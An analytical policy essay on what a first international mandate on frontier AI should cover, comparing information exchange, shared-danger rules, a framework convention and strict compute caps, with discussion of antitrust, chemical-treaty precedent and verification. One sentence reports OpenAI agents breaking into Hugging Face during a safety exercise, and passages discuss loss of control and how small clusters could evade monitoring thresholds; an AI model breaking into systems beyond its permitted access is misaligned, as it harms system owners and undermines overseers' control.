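Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request by AI companies to Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is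 reasonable, since an agreement among today's leaders to slow down could also protect their profits.

Companies don't need an antitrust exemption for everything. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. In 2014, US antitrust authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. So the law is clearest about incident data and test methods, which are also the easiest subjects for companies to agree on.

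Official guidance on the harder subjects was still missing in late 2026. In December 2024 the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began consulting on new ones in February 2026, but *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that they had not replaced the old ones by the summer. The Justice Department was reportedly considering an update, and the head of its antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a concern. On 3 December the department announced guidance on AI, but *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (STL.News, 2026) describes it as advice for prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes.

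Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick official replies to specific proposals. One cited a 1978 case in which engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. Developers who agreed to slow down because competition was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

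A law that set the pace would avoid much of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Tam notes in *United States* that bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

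### How chemical companies shaped inspections

Companies can also influence a treaty that only governments may sign. Governments drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention under their 1984 mandate had to decide how to inspect an industry that makes many chemical weapon ingredients for lawful purposes. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can also be made into mustard gas. Inspectors would have to enter commercial plants, whose owners worried about their trade secrets.

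In September 1989 Australia held a conference in Canberra that brought together chemical companies and officials from more than 60 countries. The conference had no power to negotiate the convention, but the industry's representatives publicly supported a complete ban on chemical weapons and offered to help governments make it work. American, European and Japanese industry associations were already advising the negotiators. Governments and companies also held trial inspections at working plants, where they could learn which records inspectors needed.

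The convention reflects much of this work. Its routine inspections vary in strictness with the chemical and the quantity. For widely used chemicals such as phosgene, a plant site must generally be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200. A separate annex protects confidential information. Each government has to pass laws that apply the convention's duties to its own companies, so companies are bound without being parties.

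Companies can use the same access to weaken the rules. The convention's quantity thresholds leave out smaller plants, and its general inspection rules exempt sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. Governments may have chosen these limits to save inspectors' time, but the limits also suited the industry. The negotiations on biological weapons inspections are a stronger warning, because American drug companies opposed routine visits to their sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, partly because of the risk to confidential business information. It also feared for its biodefence programmes and doubted that inspectors could detect a violation.

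Supporters of industry involvement can reply that excluding companies does not remove their influence. Inspection rules written without them may not work in a real plant, and the companies can still lobby legislatures against ratification. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. They also had a commercial reason to support it, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

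Chemical companies earned almost nothing from chemical weapons and wanted to separate their business from them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from the models that an agreement would restrict. The chemical case therefore supports using companies' knowledge to design inspections more than letting them decide how strict the limits should be. METR's work inside Anthropic could serve as a trial inspection, since it may show what evaluators can learn without seeing a model's architecture. But Anthropic volunteered, and a trial at a reluctant company would probably reveal more about the problems inspectors would face.

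## What should a first mandate on frontier AI cover?

Researchers and policy groups have given four main answers. Governments could exchange information without negotiating anything binding, reach an agreement on a few dangers they all fear, adopt a framework convention, or limit the training of advanced models from the start. Researchers and policy groups disagree mostly about how soon AI will become far more dangerous, whether governments could check each other's compliance, and whether a small deal makes a larger one more likely.

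### Exchange information and sign nothing

The week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommended that the United States talk to China about AI without signing any agreement. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, favours crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes any enforceable limit.

R Street bases this advice on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects cheating on an AI treaty to be just as hard to detect, because a research programme that obeys the treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. But the 1972 convention has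 no inspections, so it is weak evidence against a treaty that has them.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the talks in more detail. American and Chinese experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models and to reduce a short list of risks. The list might include cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The subject of the talks is fairly precise, but neither government would adopt a safeguard in exchange for the other doing so. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would constrain both countries' AI to some extent.

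Talks like these need no verification because they involve no commitments, but they do need suitable delegates. MacCarthy and Schonander want both sides to send senior officials and technical experts, because at the 2024 Geneva meeting the United States sent specialists and China sent diplomats. They would keep export controls, restrictions on open-source models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Other countries could join later, in a network of specialised agencies without regulatory powers. The two governments might agree on red lines once they trust each other more.

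The main weakness is that exchanging information does not remove the incentive to race. In the earlier example, companies G and H each did better by racing whatever the other did, and comparing test methods would not change that. MacCarthy and Schonander could reply that many safeguards are worth adopting even if other countries do not adopt them. The American government has good reason to stop an American model from helping terrorists, whatever China does. This reply answers the objection well for misuse but poorly for slowing development, because a country that slows alone may lose its lead.

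### Begin with a few shared dangers

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies four dangers that concern very different governments: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of the public, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control.

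The commentary favours common rules for identifying models that need extra scrutiny, testing models before release, and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. A model would need extra scrutiny if its training took at least 10^26 to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a chip performs) and its abilities went well beyond those of earlier models. Reportable incidents could include stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and a significant loss of control. The proposal is much more exact than the US–China incident channel, which has no public definition of an incident.

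Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with an even narrower subject, how the United States and China test models for extreme risks. This is close to the first answer, but he also wants both governments to accept that these risks are real and to set up guardrails against misuse. Neither government would explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He would involve companies as technical advisers and reject any deal that traded chips for safety commitments. Other countries would build on what the two governments had agreed.

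Verification would be partial. The United States can test most Chinese models itself, because their developers publish the weights, but China can't examine the leading American models in the same way. Incident reports are harder to check, since a government would discover a missing report only if it learned of the incident from another source.

The GCSP commentary overstates how far governments agree. Its American examples include a voluntary testing scheme and a draft bill, and one of its Chinese examples is a laboratory's framework. Similar domestic rules show that governments have similar worries, but not that they would accept duties to one another. The commentary also claims that civil aviation rules grew from narrow beginnings, but governments signed a general air navigation convention in Paris in 1919, when commercial flying had barely begun.

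A more serious objection is that tests before release may come too late. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Supporters could reply that governments can require earlier tests once they have learned from the first ones, and that a duty to report incidents would have applied in this case. This reply holds only if early incidents are small enough to learn from.

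### A framework convention with some exact duties

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, proposes a framework convention open to all states and covering most international questions about AI. Writing in 2024, they feared that the United States and its allies would otherwise write a treaty on safety while China led poorer countries into a separate one on sharing the benefits. A single convention could cover both subjects, and governments could then make concessions on one in return for concessions on the other.

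The convention would set exact duties on subjects where states already agree and general ones elsewhere, with protocols to add detail. Villalobos and Maas suggest prohibiting advanced systems that might be misaligned (pursue goals their developers did not intend) or that could plan far ahead. Such a ban would be harder to agree on now, because companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Villalobos and Maas also want an international institution to verify compliance immediately. If governments won't accept a detailed verification system, the convention could set up a basic one for the parties to develop.

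Villalobos and Maas recognise that framework conventions often produce vague duties and slow protocols. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose framework conventions because they are already deadlocked, which makes the protocols hard to negotiate too.

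One proposal is for the convention to list its future protocols, perhaps with deadlines, and to reserve benefits such as market access for states that comply. Protocols can follow quickly, as when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its parent convention on ozone. But a deadline alone achieves little, and the plastics treaty negotiators missed theirs. The incentives are more promising, though the United States would have to supply many of them and says it rejects global governance of AI.

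### Limit dangerous development from the start

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for stopping AI development before it produces systems far more capable than people at every cognitive task. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers such systems likely to cause human extinction if built with present methods. The paper argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

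Their draft treaty has the most exact subject of the four. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Requires approval and listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
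| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Prohibited |

The limits are low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times as much computation as the treaty would allow. Scher and his co-authors chose low limits because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. They would also restrict research because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in a little over four years.

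The United States and China would form an executive council that decides by consensus. A technical body would track chips, and both governments would also run their own checks. Security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure would encourage other countries to join, and sanctions would pressure them to do so. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to the treaty, beginning with a joint declaration and limited information sharing. The first steps would look much like the second answer, but a mandate based on the draft would commit the parties to training limits as the goal.

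*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic treaty. Developers that exceed a certain amount of computation would face audits of their models, security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The American institute, CAISI, has no such power, so the United States would probably need a new law.

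Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China wants strict limits, but they think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and would then need a text ready. Even convinced leaders might reject this text because it would require governments to track researchers as well as chips, which could help an authoritarian state control its people. The reply is that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom much more, but this will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

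### How would the limits end?

The talks also have to settle when limits on AI should loosen or lapse, because companies and governments will not want to give up the benefits indefinitely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this question for a treaty that caps the computation used in training. He reviewed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specified what would have to be achieved before the whole treaty ended. Their provisions on ending mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

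Finke used four criteria to grade possible conditions for raising the cap. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the risks have fallen, and verifiable if the parties can tell whether it has been met. It respects sovereignty if states keep control of their own policy, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used similar terms successfully.

| When the cap could rise | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
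|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed period | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When extraordinary events justify withdrawal | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| When safety research and other preparations are sufficient | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The most accurate condition is hard to write because experts disagree about which preparations would be enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions. If the parties can't agree on them within the five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse.

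The default gives an advantage to whichever government prefers it. Under Finke's terms, a government that wants the limits to end can reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Under the MIRI draft, which has no end date, either member of the executive council can keep the limits in place by refusing to change them. Negotiators will fight over the default, so a mandate should at least require them to settle it.

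A fixed cap also weakens as training methods improve. If they kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, after five years the cap would allow a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. To avoid this, Finke's plan needs either a falling cap or restrictions on research.

Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. He chose four months because the fastest completed frontier data centre took that long to build, and he wanted signatories to be able to stay ahead of an outsider that started building one. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, to try to stop states from leaving in order to race. If there were no capable outsider, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause, partly because he regards the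 Washington Naval Treaty as a relative success, though R Street uses the same treaty as a warning.

An exit clause may make governments more willing to sign, and a short term may shorten the bargaining, as Fearon's model suggests. But with a short term, companies could also stockpile chips and plan large training runs for the day the cap expires.

### Four sample mandates

The sentences below are illustrations, and nobody has proposed these exact words. The deadlines and the voting rule are invented because the proposals mostly leave them out.

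| Answer | Illustrative mandate |
|---|---|
| Exchange only | "American and Chinese officials and technical experts shall meet every three months to compare methods of testing frontier models and reducing cyber, weapons and infrastructure risks, and shall negotiate no commitments." |
| A few shared dangers | "The United States and China shall agree within one year on common tests for models that could help non-state groups carry out cyber or biological attacks, and on a duty to report listed AI incidents within 72 hours." |
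| Framework convention | "All UN member states may negotiate, by the end of 2029 and by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, a binding convention on AI with agreed prohibitions, a body to verify them, and a timetable for protocols on safety and sharing benefits." |
| Strict limits | "The United States and China, with any state that accepts this aim, shall negotiate within one year a verifiable treaty that caps the computation used to train AI, restricts research that would defeat the cap, and sets terms for changing it and withdrawing." |

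The last mandate leaves the size of the cap to the negotiators, much as the mercury mandate contained no numbers. China and the United States could then begin negotiating without first agreeing on 10^24 FLOP, but they might later find that no figure is acceptable to both.

### If a rival refuses inspection

The exchange mandate includes no inspections, so a government that hid its work would lose little except access to the other side's methods. Concealment would be only slightly easier to deal with under the mandate on shared dangers. If China declined to show how it had tested a model, the United States could withhold its own test results, but neither government could prove that the other had concealed an incident.

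Under the framework convention, the verification body could report the refusal, and members could withhold trade or other benefits. This could work against a small state but would be much less effective against the United States or China, which supply many of those benefits.

The strict treaty depends most on inspection, yet the MIRI draft lets either leading power block an inspection of its own sites, because the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus. The draft says it follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could fall back on its own intelligence and then on sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Strikes between two nuclear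 powers would be extremely dangerous, so threatening them would not be very credible. Negotiators could copy the chemical weapons rule, but with only two members on the council, they would need to let a single member approve an inspection.

### If a new training method defeats the threshold

A developer might find a method that needs far less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that an earlier advance, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

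The exchange mandate has no threshold, so the method would not undermine it, but the developer's government would have little reason to mention a commercial secret. Under the second mandate, a threshold based only on computation would miss the new model. The GCSP commentary's approach reduces this problem by also considering what models can do and reviewing the threshold as methods improve. The duty to report incidents would still apply however the developer trained the model.

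A framework convention could fail if its procedures make the threshold too slow to change. Governments might need years to ratify a change to a threshold in the treaty itself, but they could change it at their next meeting if it were in an annex that the parties could amend by vote.

The MIRI draft allows quicker changes, since the head of its technical body could lower the threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. But Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a run of 10^24 would take almost two years. With a method seven times as efficient, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in a little over three months. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research, but acknowledges that an approach needing few chips could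 defeat the treaty.

### If a third state catches up

A third country could join an exchange of information later, and nobody would have lost anything by starting without it. Its absence would be a bigger problem for the second mandate, because terrorists could use a model from that country instead of an American or Chinese one. The United States and China could offer it their tests and incident reports if it adopted the same rules.

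The framework convention works best in this case. The third state would probably have helped write it and might already be a party, though it would be bound only by whatever duties the convention contained at that point.

Strict limits would hold back the original parties while the newcomer advanced. Scher and colleagues would deny the newcomer chips, then use sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Finke's four-month clause would let the original parties leave and compete, which would restart the race the treaty had stopped. The United States made a similar complaint about the INF Treaty, which bound it but not China. A mandate for strict limits therefore needs an early plan for bringing in other capable states.

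### How much time remains?

Talks on cyber misuse are urgent whatever one believes about superintelligence, because some of the dangers already exist. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and withheld the model from the public. Finke puts the usual gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months. If that gap applied to Mythos, a Chinese developer would have had a similar model by about November.

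The timing of the larger danger is much harder to predict. In their 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues reported that independent experts' median estimates of when AI could automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. They think progress could speed up sharply once that happens. Some people who build frontier AI now take this possibility seriously, as the employees' letter of July 2026 and Amodei's November proposal show. Their companies benefit when people think their models are powerful, but a call for limits on their own work is still some evidence that they are sincere.

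Past negotiations suggest that these dates could be tight. The mercury negotiators finished almost four years after receiving their mandate. If governments adopted an AI mandate in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, they would have a text in late 2030 and would still need to ratify it. Negotiating both the mandate and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe took about three and a half years. Counting from January 2027, that pace would produce an AI text in mid-2030.

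Short timelines therefore make strict limits more valuable but harder to achieve in time. They also weaken the case for a framework convention with protocols to follow. The first two answers could produce something within months, but they might have little effect on a race to automate research. If the longer estimates are right, governments have time to start small and build trust.

### Can anyone check compliance?

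The limits of verification depend on what the parties try to verify. Governments can count chips, so R Street is wrong to suggest that AI has nothing comparable to a battleship's tonnage. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and inspectors can trace many of them through sales records. According to Scher and colleagues, satellites can also detect large data centres by their size, power lines and heat.

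But a strict limit is harder to verify than a loose one. A thousand H100s running at full speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. They would draw roughly 700 kilowatts, far less than the large data centres that satellites can easily spot. The same chips would need more than three years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A treaty with the higher limit would therefore let inspectors focus on large sites, but it would also allow more capable models.

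Research is even harder to monitor, and R Street's objection is strong here. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and propose interviews, checks on employment and whistleblower protection. These measures might expose a large secret project, but the MIRI draft acknowledges that a few people with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in June 2026, examines 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time. A first AI agreement between the United States and China would probably rely on mutual inspection and need new arrangements as other states joined.

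They recommend continuous monitoring of sources such as electricity and chip-export data, and site visits when something looks wrong. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because states have been unwilling to demand an inspection of a country with a powerful ally. This would avoid the veto in the MIRI draft, though the parties would first have to agree on what counts as unusual.

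The study shows which methods governments wrote into treaties, not how often inspectors caught cheating. AI inspectors would also face problems that most earlier inspectors did not. The same chips can train a medical model or one that attacks computer networks, and the technology may change faster than inspection procedures. Existing inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 or more, so a new inspectorate would struggle to recruit people with the right skills.

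For now, governments could probably verify limits on very large training runs if they allowed access to data centres and sales records. They could partly check test results, but could not reliably verify a ban on research. This counts against both the strictest version of the fourth answer and R Street's claim that no limit on AI could be verified.

### Do small deals build support or use up pressure?

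R Street and the GCSP commentary both predict that small agreements will tend to grow. R Street warns against signing one for that reason, while the commentary recommends starting with one. Supporters of strict limits might instead fear that leaders will sign a modest agreement, claim to have dealt with the problem and move on.

History supports both predictions. The 1985 ozone convention contained no binding cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added them in 1987. But scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after governments signed the convention, so alarm about the hole may explain the protocol better than the convention does. By contrast, the 1963 partial nuclear test ban seems to have reduced public pressure for a full ban.

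Waiting for a larger deal can also fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several describe the years after 1945 as a brief period when governments seriously considered placing dangerous nuclear work under international control. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. One of the works, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead.

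For AI, this suggests that a shock might briefly make strict limits possible, but only if the terms looked fair to the country that was behind. To prepare, a government could use small-scale talks to develop tests, find hidden chips and learn whom to call on the other side. Scher and colleagues themselves recommend much of this preparation. The first mandate would be less likely to use up political pressure if it set a date for deciding on the next step and named the subjects it had left out.
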